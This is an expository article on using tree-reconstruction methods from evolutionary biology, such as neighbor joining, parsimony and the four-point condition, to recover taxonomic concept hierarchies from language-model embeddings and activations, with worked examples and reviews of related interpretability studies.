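# Recovering a neural network's concept hierarchy with tree-reconstruction methods from evolutionary biology

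## Concepts as species: the question and its vocabulary

Phylogenetics is the branch of biology that reconstructs the family trees of species. Biologists measure how different living species are, or record which traits they share, and infer the branching history that best explains the data. The calculations need only a set of items and some measurements of them, so the items could also be concepts, such as sparrow, bird and animal. The measurements could then come from inside a neural network that has learned to represent those concepts.

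As a language model processes text, it converts each of the words penguin, sparrow, eel and trout into a long list of numbers. Can a method that has only these numbers group penguin with sparrow, as birds, and eel with trout, as fish? Four items can be split into two pairs in three ways, so a random guess is right one time in three. The numbers also reflect much besides taxonomy. Because penguins swim and eat fish, a method that relies on overall similarity could well pair penguin with trout.

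### Activations, concept vectors and WordNet

A network processes its input in layers, and an activation is the vector of numbers that one layer computes for one input or token (a word or part of a word). The same word gets a different activation in every sentence, but a tree needs one entry per concept, so researchers have to condense many vectors into one. A common choice is the average, or centroid, which *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) computes from the training examples of each class. Researchers can also ignore context and use the fixed vectors that a model stores for its vocabulary. Nava and Wyart (2026) do this in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* for Google's Gemma 2B, where each vector has 2,048 numbers.

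Some researchers define "concept vector" more strictly. Park and colleagues, whose work Nava and Wyart build on, define it by its effect. Moving an activation along the vector should make the model more likely to express the concept without changing unrelated properties. For example, moving from bird to fish should change the kind of animal but not the probability that the subject is an animal. A tree built from averages will not necessarily match one built from such directions.

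Any answer also needs a reference to compare it with. The usual one is WordNet, a lexical database that orders English nouns by the relation "is a kind of". For example, an owl is a kind of bird, a bird is a kind of animal, and an animal is a kind of organism. Such an ordering is called a concept hierarchy, or taxonomy.

### Trees

A tree is a set of points and branches with exactly one path between any two points. The end points, or leaves, carry the taxa, the items to be placed, which here are concepts. Branches meet at internal nodes. Branches may have lengths, and the branching pattern without the lengths is the topology. Cutting a branch divides the taxa into two groups, and biologists call this division a split. For the four animals, the split of interest separates penguin and sparrow from eel and trout.

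The number of possible topologies grows very fast with the number of taxa. For *n* taxa there are 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 5) unrooted trees in which three branches meet at every internal node. This gives three trees for four taxa, about two million for ten and about 10³⁰ for 26.

Unlike an unrooted tree, a rooted tree has a designated starting point, which gives every branch a direction. A concept hierarchy needs this direction because "is a kind of" is a directed relation. An unrooted tree can separate the two birds from the two fish without showing whether they are sibling groups or whether one pair sits inside a larger group that includes the other. Biologists often settle this with an outgroup, a taxon they already know lies outside the rest, such as oak for the four animals.

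Branch lengths turn a tree into a table of distances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that penguin and eel sit at the ends of branches of length 5, that sparrow and trout sit at the ends of branches of length 1, and that a middle branch of length 1 separates the birds from the fish. The long branches stand for atypical members, since a penguin is an odd bird and an eel an odd fish. Adding up the branches along each path gives:

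| | penguin | sparrow | eel | trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **penguin** | 0 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| **sparrow** | 6 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| **eel** | 11 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| **trout** | 7 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

A distance that equals the sum of branch lengths along a path in this way is additive.

### Sparse autoencoders

The single coordinates of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely reason is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. It rewrites an activation **x** as a weighted sum of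 directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant vector. Each entry *i* of the dictionary is a latent, with a direction **d**ᵢ and an activation strength *f*ᵢ. The strength comes from a linear map followed by a step that replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or on to some positive degree. Training minimises

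$$\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x}).$$

The squared error penalises poor reconstruction, and the sum, weighted by λ, penalises using many latents at once. Bricken and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 512 to 131,072 latents, on a layer of 512 neurons. In tree building, a "bird" latent could serve as a trait that some concepts have and others lack. Feature splitting and feature absorption both interfere with using latents as traits. In splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one in a wider dictionary. In absorption, a broad latent fails to fire where a narrower one has taken over its content.

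### The correspondence and its limits

| Phylogenetics | Concepts in a network |
|---|---|
| Taxon, usually a living species | A concept, such as sparrow |
| Character: a trait recorded for every taxon | An activation coordinate or an SAE latent |
| Extinct common ancestor | A more general concept, such as bird |
| Evolutionary distance | Distance between two concept vectors |
| Change along a branch | Difference between the vectors of a general and a more specific concept |

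An obvious objection to using these methods is that a network's concepts did not evolve. Two species resemble each other largely because they inherited traits from a common ancestor, but the vector for sparrow does not descend from the vector for bird, since training shaped both at the same time. If activations are arranged like a tree, the arrangement needs another cause. Nava and Wyart propose that the cause is the statistics of text, where words that are close in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often. They prove that if this association is positive and falls with distance in the hierarchy, the main directions of variation in an idealised set of word vectors separate broad branches before fine ones. In their example, the first directions separate plants from animals, and later ones separate birds from fish.

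Without a history, the "true tree" can mean either the reference taxonomy or the tree that the network's own geometry follows, if it follows one. A method that pairs penguin with trout is wrong by WordNet's taxonomy but may describe the geometry correctly. Biologists face a related problem called convergence, in which unrelated species come to look alike. *Integrating Deep Learning Derived Morphological Traits and Molecular Data for Total-Evidence Phylogenetics* (Hunt, Reyes-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) recounts a case in which distances from an image network picked up mimicry between butterfly species. This is an error for someone reconstructing evolution, but it may be what someone studying the network wants to find.

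Unlike extinct ancestors, general concepts can also often be observed directly. Bird, for example, has its own word and its own vector. Nava and Wyart test their theory on trees of 15 words, made up of eight leaves and seven more general terms. Standard phylogenetic algorithms put every observed taxon at a leaf, so they would place bird beside penguin and sparrow instead of making it their parent. The length of bird's branch would then measure how far its vector lies from the inferred ancestor of penguin and sparrow, a check biologists can rarely make because they rarely have the ancestor. A length of zero would mean that the vector sits exactly where the two species' branches join.

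A concept may also have two parents, which a tree does not allow. WordNet lists dog under both canine and domestic animal. Nava and Wyart force the graph into a tree by choosing the parents that place each word as deep as possible below the root, and they leave out words with several senses. Corter and Tversky (1986), in *Extended Similarity Trees*, give an example of the information a tree can lose. They fitted a tree to the similarities between nine drawn faces, each combining one of three shapes with one of three expressions. The tree grouped the faces by shape, so it could not show that faces with the same expression are also alike. It accounted for only 58% of the variance, and a two-dimensional map did about equally well.

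### Three families of methods, and ordinary clustering

Distance methods reduce the data to a table like the one above and try to find a tree whose path lengths match it. Neighbor joining, the best known of these methods, builds an unrooted tree by joining taxa pair by pair, correcting for taxa that are far from all the others.

Parsimony works directly on the characters. It scores each candidate tree by the smallest number of character changes that could have produced the traits at the leaves, and selects the tree with the lowest score.

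Likelihood methods add a model that gives the probability of each character change along a branch. They choose the tree under which the observed data are most probable. The Bayesian version, which *Learnable Topological Features for Phylogenetic Inference via Graph Neural Networks* also covers, instead assigns a probability to every tree.

Most people who want a hierarchy from a network use ordinary hierarchical clustering instead of any of these. It starts with each concept in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. In the average-linkage version, the closest clusters are those with the smallest average distance between their members. On the table above, this procedure merges sparrow with trout first, because their distance of 3 is the smallest. Penguin and eel then join one after the other, so no bird group forms. The distances fit a tree perfectly, but the clustering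 fails to recover it because the method relies on all leaves being equally far from the root. A tree with that property is called ultrametric.

The table does contain the right answer. Adding the distances within each of the three possible pairings gives 6 + 6 = 12 for penguin with sparrow and eel with trout, 11 + 3 = 14 for penguin with eel and sparrow with trout, and 7 + 7 = 14 for penguin with trout and sparrow with eel. The smallest sum identifies the correct split. The four-point condition requires the two larger sums to be equal, as they are here, and a distance must meet this condition on every four taxa to be additive.

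Clustering also returns a tree for any input, including points scattered at random. Neighbor joining does the same, so switching algorithms does not by itself prevent spurious trees. Phylogenetics also provides a condition for testing whether distances fit a tree. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) and *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry* (2026) both apply it without building a tree. They take half the difference between the two largest sums, which is zero on a perfect tree, and divide it by the largest distance in the data so that models of different scale can be compared. The word-embedding study also computes this quantity on null data, because a small value is hard to interpret without knowing how small it would be if there were no hierarchy.

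### Trees of human similarity judgments

Psychologists faced this choice of models when they asked how people's judgments of similarity are organised. In *Additive Similarity Trees*, Sattath and Tversky (1977) represented objects as the leaves of a tree and the dissimilarity of two objects as the length of the path between them, and introduced a program, ADDTREE, that fits such trees to data. They offered the additive tree as a less restrictive alternative to the ultrametric tree of hierarchical clustering, and argued that trees have some advantages over spatial maps. Some of their data came from Nancy Henley, who had studied the meanings of animal terms, so the work is a close precedent in subject as well as method.

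Later work tested the tree against a spatial alternative. In *Spatial Versus Tree Representations of Proximity Data*, Pruzansky, Tversky and Carroll (1982) generated artificial data from either a tree or a plane and fitted both models to each data set. The model that matched the source of the data fitted better at every noise level. On most of about twenty real data sets, one model fitted clearly better than the other. Two properties of the data helped to show which model was appropriate: how skewed the distribution of distances was, and how many triples of objects formed elongated triangles.

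Victor, Aguilar and Waraich (2025) have since developed indices to test whether similarity judgments fit ultrametric or additive trees, and suggest that additive trees may be characteristic of semantic domains. They also note that points on a line are a special case of an additive tree. Minute, hour, day and year could therefore pass the four-point test without forming a taxonomy.

### What researchers have tried on networks

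Much of the work that combines neural networks with phylogenetic algorithms uses measurements from the network to build a tree of something other than the network's own concepts. *Male and female contributions to diversity among birdwing butterfly images* averages a network's image vectors for each species and runs neighbor joining on the distances between the averages. *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages* (2026) does the same with languages as taxa and distances from the translation model M2M-100. Path lengths on the resulting tree correlate at 0.988 with the original distances, so the tree represents those distances well, but this doesn't prove that its topology is right.

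Parsimony also has such a precedent. Hunt and colleagues trained a network on photographs of rove beetles, averaged its 128 output traits for each genus, and used the averages as characters. On their own, the traits were informative but did worse than DNA. A Bayesian analysis was impractical because the only suitable program the team knew of could not handle missing taxa in continuous traits. Activations are also continuous, so researchers studying concepts would face the same shortage of tools.

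Other studies use the known tree in training. Brandenburg, Hack and Mosig (2025), in *A quartet-based approach for inferring phylogenetically informative features*, report that features from a network trained only to classify carry little phylogenetic information, and train a network so that its distances fit a reference tree. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* examines a DNA model and more than 2,400 bacterial species. Distances between the species' average activations, measured along the curved surface they lie on, already track evolutionary distance. Fitting a projection to the known distances raises the correlation to 0.98, and the correlation is about 0.9 for groups of species left out of the fitting. The held-out figure is more informative because a projection fitted to a tree will reproduce some of that tree anyway.

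Researchers who treat concepts themselves as the taxa have relied on clustering. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) arranges an image network's animal classes in a branching diagram and finds that the diagram matches a phylogenetic tree "to an astonishing degree". But results vary, and one of the trees in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* groups bird with deer under the automatically chosen name "avifaunal".

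The closest precedent in a language model is an experiment in an appendix to *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The team asked Gemma 2 2B for the class, order and family of 26 animals. For each animal and question, they extracted a component, which is a group of SAE latents that fire together across neighbouring layers. The class component was generally contained in the order component, which was generally contained in the family component. The team then clustered the animals by the overlap between their family components. The resulting taxonomy was very accurate for classes but had notable mistakes for orders and families. Since the prompts asked about taxonomy, some of the overlap may come from the answers the model was preparing rather than from its representation of the animals. The team left the experiment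 out of the main paper because the model answered some of the questions wrongly.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have built a parsimony or likelihood tree over the concepts in a language model, or to have compared all three families of methods on the same activations. We therefore have to infer how those methods would behave in a language model from their theory and their record in biology.

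## Evidence that activations carry taxonomic structure

A tree method can recover a taxonomy only if the vectors contain one. Two theories describe how vectors could encode a taxonomy. In the first, the vector of a specific concept equals the vector of the more general concept plus a perpendicular vector that refines it. In the second, the similarity of two words falls exponentially with the number of steps between them in WordNet. Researchers have tested both theories mainly on unembeddings, the fixed vectors a language model uses to score each vocabulary item as the next token. Less evidence comes from activations in the middle of a network, and all of it is from open models with at most 14 billion parameters.

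### A child concept as its parent plus a refinement

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model's computation. The model has turned the text so far into a vector **λ**, and it gives each token *y* a probability proportional to exp(**λ** · **γ**(*y*)), where **γ**(*y*) is the token's unembedding. Adding a vector **v** to **λ** therefore changes the log-odds of token *y* over token *z* by **v** · (**γ**(*y*) − **γ**(*z*)).

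Park and colleagues define concept vectors so that adding the vector for animal makes animal words more likely and leaves everything else unchanged, including the odds of a mammal word against a bird word. Every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector, because otherwise adding the vector would favour some animals over others. They expect real models to meet this condition only approximately.

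The refinement from animal to bird distinguishes birds from other animals, and adding the animal vector must leave that distinction alone. The two vectors must therefore be perpendicular:

$$\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{bird}}-\boldsymbol\ell_{\text{animal}})=0.$$

In an invented example, animal could be (3, 0, 0), bird (3, 2, 0) and fish (3, 0, 2). Bird and fish share the animal component, so their cosine similarity is high, at 0.69. Successive refinements down a chain are also perpendicular, so in this account squared distances add up along the chain.

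The theorem holds only for a particular way of measuring angles. Park and colleagues first whiten the unembeddings, which means that they subtract the mean and rescale the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

$$\mathbf g(y)=\mathrm{Cov}(\boldsymbol\gamma)^{-1/2}\,(\boldsymbol\gamma(y)-\mathbb E[\boldsymbol\gamma]).$$

For the test, they took WordNet's synsets, which are sets of synonyms, and assigned each one all the words below it in the hierarchy. They kept the 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets that had at least 50 words in Gemma 2B's vocabulary. For each synset, they estimated a vector on which the projections of its words have a high average and little spread.

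When they estimated a vector from 70% of a synset's words, the other 30% projected onto it about as far as the theory requires, and random words projected close to zero. When they shuffled the unembeddings among the words, the held-out words also projected close to zero. So the words of a category share a component. The vectors of sibling categories, such as bird and mammal, were also similar, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

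The team also added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the model's final vector. This raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds between mammal and reptile words changed by an average of only −0.06. Individual mammal–reptile pairs did move, however, as the standard deviation of their changes was 1.22. Each pair's shift is the same for every prompt, because it depends only on the added vector and the two words' unembeddings. The experiment therefore measures the unembeddings again and doesn't test what the model would write.

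### Whether the right angles mean anything

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that Park's result is trivial. They got the same right angles when they ran Park's code on five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred unrelated objects, and again when they used a random, untrained unembedding matrix. They also found that words for joy scored around zero on the sadness axis, although one would expect opposites to have negative values.

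Golechha and colleagues explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors **a** to **f** exactly perpendicular, and we can scale each to length 1. If we call the first three tokens a category, its vector under Park's definition is their average, (**a** + **b** + **c**)/3. The inner product of this vector with **a** is 1/3, and its squared length is also 1/3, so the refinement from the category to **a** is perpendicular to the category, even though the category was chosen arbitrarily. (Golechha and colleagues write the category as a sum, for which this product isn't zero, but the argument works with the average.) Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make them all perpendicular. But two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are usually close to perpendicular, since the cosine between them has a standard deviation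 of only about 0.02.

The 2025 version of Park's paper contains controls that address this objection. In one, the team replaced each true parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that this shift is nearly inevitable, whatever the words mean. If child **c** and random parent **r** are unrelated, then (**c** − **r**) · **r** is close to −‖**r**‖². For vectors of equal length, the cosine would be about −0.71.

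Park and colleagues also ran a more informative control, to which Lee's criticism doesn't apply. When they first shuffled the unembeddings, the right angles remained, as the objection would suggest. They attribute this to a child's words also being among its parent's words. They therefore estimated each vector from its own independently drawn 70% of the words, so that the child's sample was no longer contained in the parent's. The true vectors stayed nearly perpendicular, while the cosine for shuffled vectors fell to about −0.2, or nine of the standard deviations mentioned above.

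Still, the right angles are weaker evidence for a taxonomy than they seem. Suppose each category's vector were the plain average of its words' vectors, and each of the parent's words belonged to exactly one child. The parent's vector would then be a weighted average of its children's vectors, and the inner products in Park's theorem would average to zero over the children, whatever the words and however they were grouped. Park's estimator isn't a plain average, but the team describes the two as similar. The similarity of siblings is better evidence, since siblings mostly have no words in common.

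Applying this account to activations poses a further problem. Even in Gemma's unembeddings, the right angles disappear without whitening, and Park and colleagues' whitening method works only for the final layer. They leave the geometry of the internal layers as an open question.

### A layout that follows from word co-occurrence

Nava and Wyart derive the geometry from text statistics instead of from what concept vectors should do. They begin with word2vec, an older method that learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together, here within 16 words of each other in Wikipedia, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be their separate frequencies. The inner product of the two word vectors then approximates

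$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)},$$

which lies between −2 and 2 and is positive when the words meet more often than chance.

The central assumption is that *M* depends only on *d*, the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy. Averages over thousands of word pairs fit an exponential curve:

$$f(d)=\alpha e^{-\beta d},\qquad \alpha=1.967,\quad \beta=1.235.$$

Nava and Wyart appear to take the constants from all of WordNet's nouns, and they then apply them to a small taxonomy of organisms. The expected similarity is 0.57 for a parent and child, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for words four steps apart. Each step multiplies the similarity by the same factor, so the negative logarithm of the similarity is additive in this account.

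The theory concerns the eigenvectors of the table of similarities, which are the main directions in which the word vectors vary. Each eigenvalue measures how much they vary along its direction. In a regular tree, swapping the two branches below any node leaves every distance unchanged. Nava and Wyart prove from this symmetry that each eigenvector either depends only on a word's level in the hierarchy or contrasts the two branches below a single node. They also prove that the largest eigenvalue among the contrasts below a higher node is at least as large as the largest among those below a lower node.

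Their organism tree has seven words: organism, then plant and animal, then flower, tree, bird and fish. They don't list its eigenvalues, but their formulas and the fitted constants give these values:

| Direction | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | None: all seven words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | Plants against animals |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | Bird against fish, and flower against tree |
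| 5 | 1.73 | General against specific words |
| 6 | 1.20 | Plants against animals, with opposite signs at the two levels |
| 7 | 1.06 | Differences between levels |

The split between plants and animals is much stronger than the rest. The finer splits are only slightly stronger than direction 5, which is unrelated to branching, so a little noise could mix them with it. A method that uses these vectors should therefore find broad groups more easily than narrow ones.

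In an earlier theory, presented in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019), a network also learns broad distinctions before fine ones. The network is trained to predict the properties of items, using data from a branching process in which properties pass down a tree and sometimes change on the way. Nava and Wyart object that this theory covers supervised learning, in which someone supplies the properties to predict, and so does not extend to word embeddings.

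A calculation that Nava and Wyart do not make connects the two theories. If a two-state property flips with probability ε on each branch, the correlation between two items *d* branches apart is (1 − 2ε)^*d*, an exponential curve like theirs. Their value of β corresponds to a flip probability of about 35% per branch. Biologists use the same process as their simplest model of how traits evolve. If the fitted curve held exactly, the pairwise similarities between a network's concepts would have the same form as those between species whose traits evolved this way on a tree, even though concepts have no ancestry.

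### Tests on sampled subtrees

To test the theory beyond one example, Nava and Wyart reduced WordNet to 11,735 nouns and sampled complete binary trees of 15 words, with three levels below the root. Only 21 root words had enough suitable descendants, and they used up to 5,000 trees for each. They then measured how much the leading *k* directions in the real vectors overlap with those the theory implies, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match and averages *k*/15 for random directions.

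Both word2vec and Gemma 2B's unembeddings scored well above a baseline in which the team shuffled vectors across the whole vocabulary. They also beat a stricter baseline that keeps the same 15 vectors in each tree but assigns them to random positions. With trees of two levels below the root, the team could test 144 root words, and most of these beat the stricter baseline too. The result also holds without whitening, so whitening cannot have produced it. The number of dimensions alone cannot explain it either, because the shuffled vectors have just as many. Both points matter for the dispute over Park's right angles.

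Nava and Wyart also reproduced Park's right angles from co-occurrence alone. They built artificial vectors whose similarities follow the fitted curve, then used Park's method to estimate category vectors from them, again with independent 70% samples. The refinements were nearly perpendicular to their parents, with more variation than in Gemma. Co-occurrence is therefore enough to explain the pattern without a special mechanism for hierarchies in the model.

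The two accounts use different vectors for animal. Park and colleagues estimate theirs from all the animal words, while Nava and Wyart use the vector of the word "animal" itself. On the fitted curve, that word's vector has a squared length of 1.97 and an inner product of 0.57 with the vector for "bird", so the step from "animal" to "bird" has a cosine of about −0.60 with "animal", far from a right angle. Park's layout should therefore apply to category vectors but not to the vectors of general words, and a tree builder who includes general terms as taxa has to choose between the two kinds of vector.

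A more serious limitation is that the fitted curve describes averages. The full model includes a fluctuation term for each pair of words, but the theory leaves this term out. The word "penguin" often appears near "fish", an association that belongs in the fluctuation term. The association hardly affects an average over thousands of pairs, but it could put "penguin" on the wrong branch of a tree with four leaves.

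### Parents and children in the middle layers

Nava and Wyart also tested middle-layer activations from Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using single-word prompts. The activations matched the theory better than shuffled vectors did, but much less well than the unembeddings did.

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used labelled examples to look for taxonomic information in the middle layers. In a prompt such as "Tokyo is part of", they took the activation for "Tokyo" at one layer and for "Japan" at a later layer, and approximated the computation between the two with a linear map. Running the map backwards gives each parent a direction in the space of its children. They fitted a separate map for each level of each of five hierarchies: locations, persons, organisations, organisms and research topics. They kept only relations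 that the model answered correctly.

They tested the maps on branches that they had not used for fitting. In the location hierarchy, for example, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction gives the largest inner product. In a second test, they subtracted the direction of the true parent from the child's activation and added that of another parent. This steering succeeded if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one. For organisms, the results were:

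| Model | Accuracy | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

When the team shuffled the parent labels within each level, average accuracy over the five hierarchies fell from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. The maps therefore match individual children with their parents, rather than only separating general terms from specific ones. Steering is much less reliable, especially in Qwen3 14B, so a parent can be read from an activation even when the direction used to read it barely affects the model's answer.

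In Llama 3.1 8B, the linear maps reached an average accuracy of 0.75. Representing each parent by the average of its children's activations, much as many researchers do when they build hierarchies from centroids, reached only 0.40. The useful information lay in a limited set of directions. Results were best at about 150 to 250 dimensions, and the directions that worked for steering differed between hierarchies. This matters for tree building because an ordinary distance also gives weight to all the other directions. That may explain why Sakata and colleagues could read parents from middle layers while Nava and Wyart, who compared whole vectors, found only a weak match.

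Some of the errors resemble the penguin problem. For Llama 3.1 8B's activation for dolphin, the maps correctly gave Cetacea at the lower level but gave fish instead of mammal at the higher level. For the Chinese city of Leping, they gave India as the country and Eastern Asia as the region. Each level has its own map, so the answers need not form a consistent tree.

The team also tested whether changing a direct parent affects more distant ancestors. Steering the city of Tiberias from Israel to Morocco also moved its region from Western Asia to Northern Africa and its continent from Asia to Africa. Across the location hierarchy in Llama 3.1 8B, when all three levels should have changed, the country changed in 30% of cases, the region in 56% and the continent in 63%. When the higher levels should have stayed the same, they stayed the same in 85% of cases. The activations therefore link the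 levels to some extent, and the broader levels changed more often than the country.

All of these vectors also depend on the prompt. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, put about 1,000 words into prompts that drew attention to their category, sensory properties or typical situations. The strongest common direction accounted for at most 15% of the variation in how the words moved between prompts. The distances between words, which a uniform shift would preserve, can therefore differ from prompt to prompt, and so can a tree built from them. Concrete words moved in more consistent directions than abstract ones, so animals may be among the easier cases.

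In all the experiments on hierarchies, the researchers knew the tree in advance and used it to choose the words for each category, select regular subtrees, or label parents and children. Their controls show that the reference taxonomy matches the vectors better than a random arrangement does. This is a weaker result than recovering an unknown tree, which requires the correct tree to fit better than nearly identical ones. A taxonomy that misplaced dolphin among the fish but was otherwise correct would probably beat a random arrangement by nearly as much as the correct one.

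## Which distance adds up along a tree, and whether activations pass the test

The two theories of how vectors encode a taxonomy imply that different distances add up along the tree. If each concept is its parent plus a perpendicular refinement, squared Euclidean distance adds up. If similarity falls exponentially with the number of steps, the logarithm of the similarity adds up. Ordinary Euclidean distance adds up in neither case, and using it can produce the wrong tree even when the data contain no noise. Yet most published measurements of tree-likeness in language models' vectors use it.

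### The four-point condition

Suppose the true split of four taxa puts *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*. The path from *a* to *b* and the path from *c* to *d* together cover the four outer branches once. Either of the other two pairings covers the same four branches and also crosses the middle branch twice. An additive distance therefore satisfies

$$d(a,b)+d(c,d)\;\le\;d(a,c)+d(b,d)\;=\;d(a,d)+d(b,c).$$

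The length of the middle branch is half the difference between the smallest sum and the other two. For the introduction's sums of 12, 14 and 14, that length is 1. If the middle branch has length zero, all three sums are equal and the taxa form a star, which passes the test even though it contains no groups.

If every set of four taxa passes, one tree fits the whole table. *Reeb Posets and Tree Approximations* (2018) expresses this through hyperbolicity, a measure due to the mathematician Mikhail Gromov: a finite set of distances fits a tree exactly when its hyperbolicity is zero. The definition starts from a base taxon *p* and computes, for two other taxa,

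$$(x|y)_p=\tfrac12\big(d(p,x)+d(p,y)-d(x,y)\big).$$

On a tree, this is the length shared by the paths from *p* to *x* and from *p* to *y*. The paths from trout to penguin and sparrow share a length of 2, and the path from trout to eel shares a length of 1 with each of them. The two smallest of these three values must be equal, which is the four-point condition in another form. Hyperbolicity is the largest gap between the two smallest values over all choices of taxa. Programs often save time by using a single base taxon, which can understate the hyperbolicity by up to a factor of two.

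An ultrametric distance meets a stricter condition than an additive one, because the two largest of the three distances among any three taxa must be equal. The distances among penguin, sparrow and trout were 7, 6 and 3, so they are additive but not ultrametric. Any rescaling that keeps distances in the same order, such as squaring them, turns an ultrametric into another ultrametric with the same topology. The choice among distances that differ only by such a rescaling therefore affects the topology only if some leaves are farther from the root than others.

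Word vectors do seem to differ in this way. *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Yang, B B and colleagues, 2024) reports the lengths of LLaMA3-8B's token embeddings, the vectors that represent input tokens before any processing. Category nouns such as "animal" and "fruit" averaged 0.50. More specific words, such as "dog" and "purple", averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.68. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, so a rare animal name could get a long branch for reasons unrelated to taxonomy.

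### Squared distance for perpendicular refinements

Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, convert a tree into points by giving each branch its own axis. A taxon's vector has the entry √*w* for each branch of length *w* on the path from the root, and zero elsewhere. Two taxa then differ only on the axes of the branches between them, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

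$$\lVert \mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\rVert^2=\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{path}(i,j)} w_e=d(i,j).$$

A hierarchy in which each concept adds its own perpendicular refinement has the same geometry. Each branch length is the squared length of the refinement. In the introduction's example, penguin and sparrow have branches of length 5 and 1. Their squared distance is 6, the sum of the two branch lengths, while their ordinary distance is about 2.45.

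For squared distances, the four-point equality depends on a single angle, because any four vectors satisfy

$$\big(\lVert \mathbf a-\mathbf c\rVert^2+\lVert \mathbf b-\mathbf d\rVert^2\big)-\big(\lVert \mathbf a-\mathbf d\rVert^2+\lVert \mathbf b-\mathbf c\rVert^2\big)=-2\,(\mathbf a-\mathbf b)\cdot(\mathbf c-\mathbf d).$$

The sums for the two wrong pairings are therefore equal exactly when the step from penguin to sparrow is perpendicular to the step from eel to trout. Layer and Rhodes prove the general version, in which each split of the tree divides the points into two sets that span perpendicular spaces.

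Park's theorem doesn't guarantee this. It makes the refinement from animal to bird perpendicular to the animal vector, but additivity also requires the differences among birds to be perpendicular to the differences among members of other groups. A property that varies within both groups violates this requirement. Penguin differs from sparrow partly by living in water, and so does dolphin from dog. Suppose both aquatic animals contain the same "aquatic" vector, of squared length *q*, and that the bird and mammal vectors are a squared distance *M* apart. If everything else is perpendicular, the three sums are as follows, apart from a constant that they share:

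| Pairing | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|
| Penguin with sparrow, dolphin with dog | 2*q* |
| Penguin with dolphin, sparrow with dog | 2*M* |
| Penguin with dog, sparrow with dolphin | 2*M* + 2*q* |

The correct pairing has the smallest sum only when *q* is less than *M*. If the model represents living in water more strongly than the difference between birds and mammals, the method pairs penguin with dolphin.

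Biologists can also derive squared distance from Brownian motion, their standard model for a continuous trait that drifts at random. In this model, the variance of the change along each branch is proportional to the branch's length, and lineages change independently after they separate, so the expected squared difference between two species is proportional to the length of the path between them. The average over 2,048 independent traits would typically fall within about 3% of the expected value. De Vienne and colleagues first used this model to justify the link between trees and Euclidean points, but their argument had a gap, and Layer and Rhodes replaced it with the geometric proof above.

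Such points can exist even when the original distances fit no tree, so their existence is not itself evidence of a tree. *The Quasi-hyperbolicity Constant of a Metric Space* (2019) recounts that Leonard Blumenthal showed this for any four items: some set of Euclidean points always has distances equal to the square roots of the original ones.

### The logarithm for exponentially falling similarity

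In the second theory, dividing the inner product α·exp(−β*d*) of two words *d* steps apart by α gives a normalised similarity of exp(−β*d*), whose negative logarithm, β*d*, is additive. The squared Euclidean distance, by contrast, is

$$\lVert \mathbf x_i-\mathbf x_j\rVert^2=2\alpha\,(1-e^{-\beta d}),$$

which levels off as *d* grows. With the constants that Nava and Wyart fitted to WordNet's nouns, it takes these values:

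| Steps apart | Normalised similarity | Squared distance | −log similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.291 | 2.79 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.085 | 3.60 | 2.47 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 3.91 | 4.94 |
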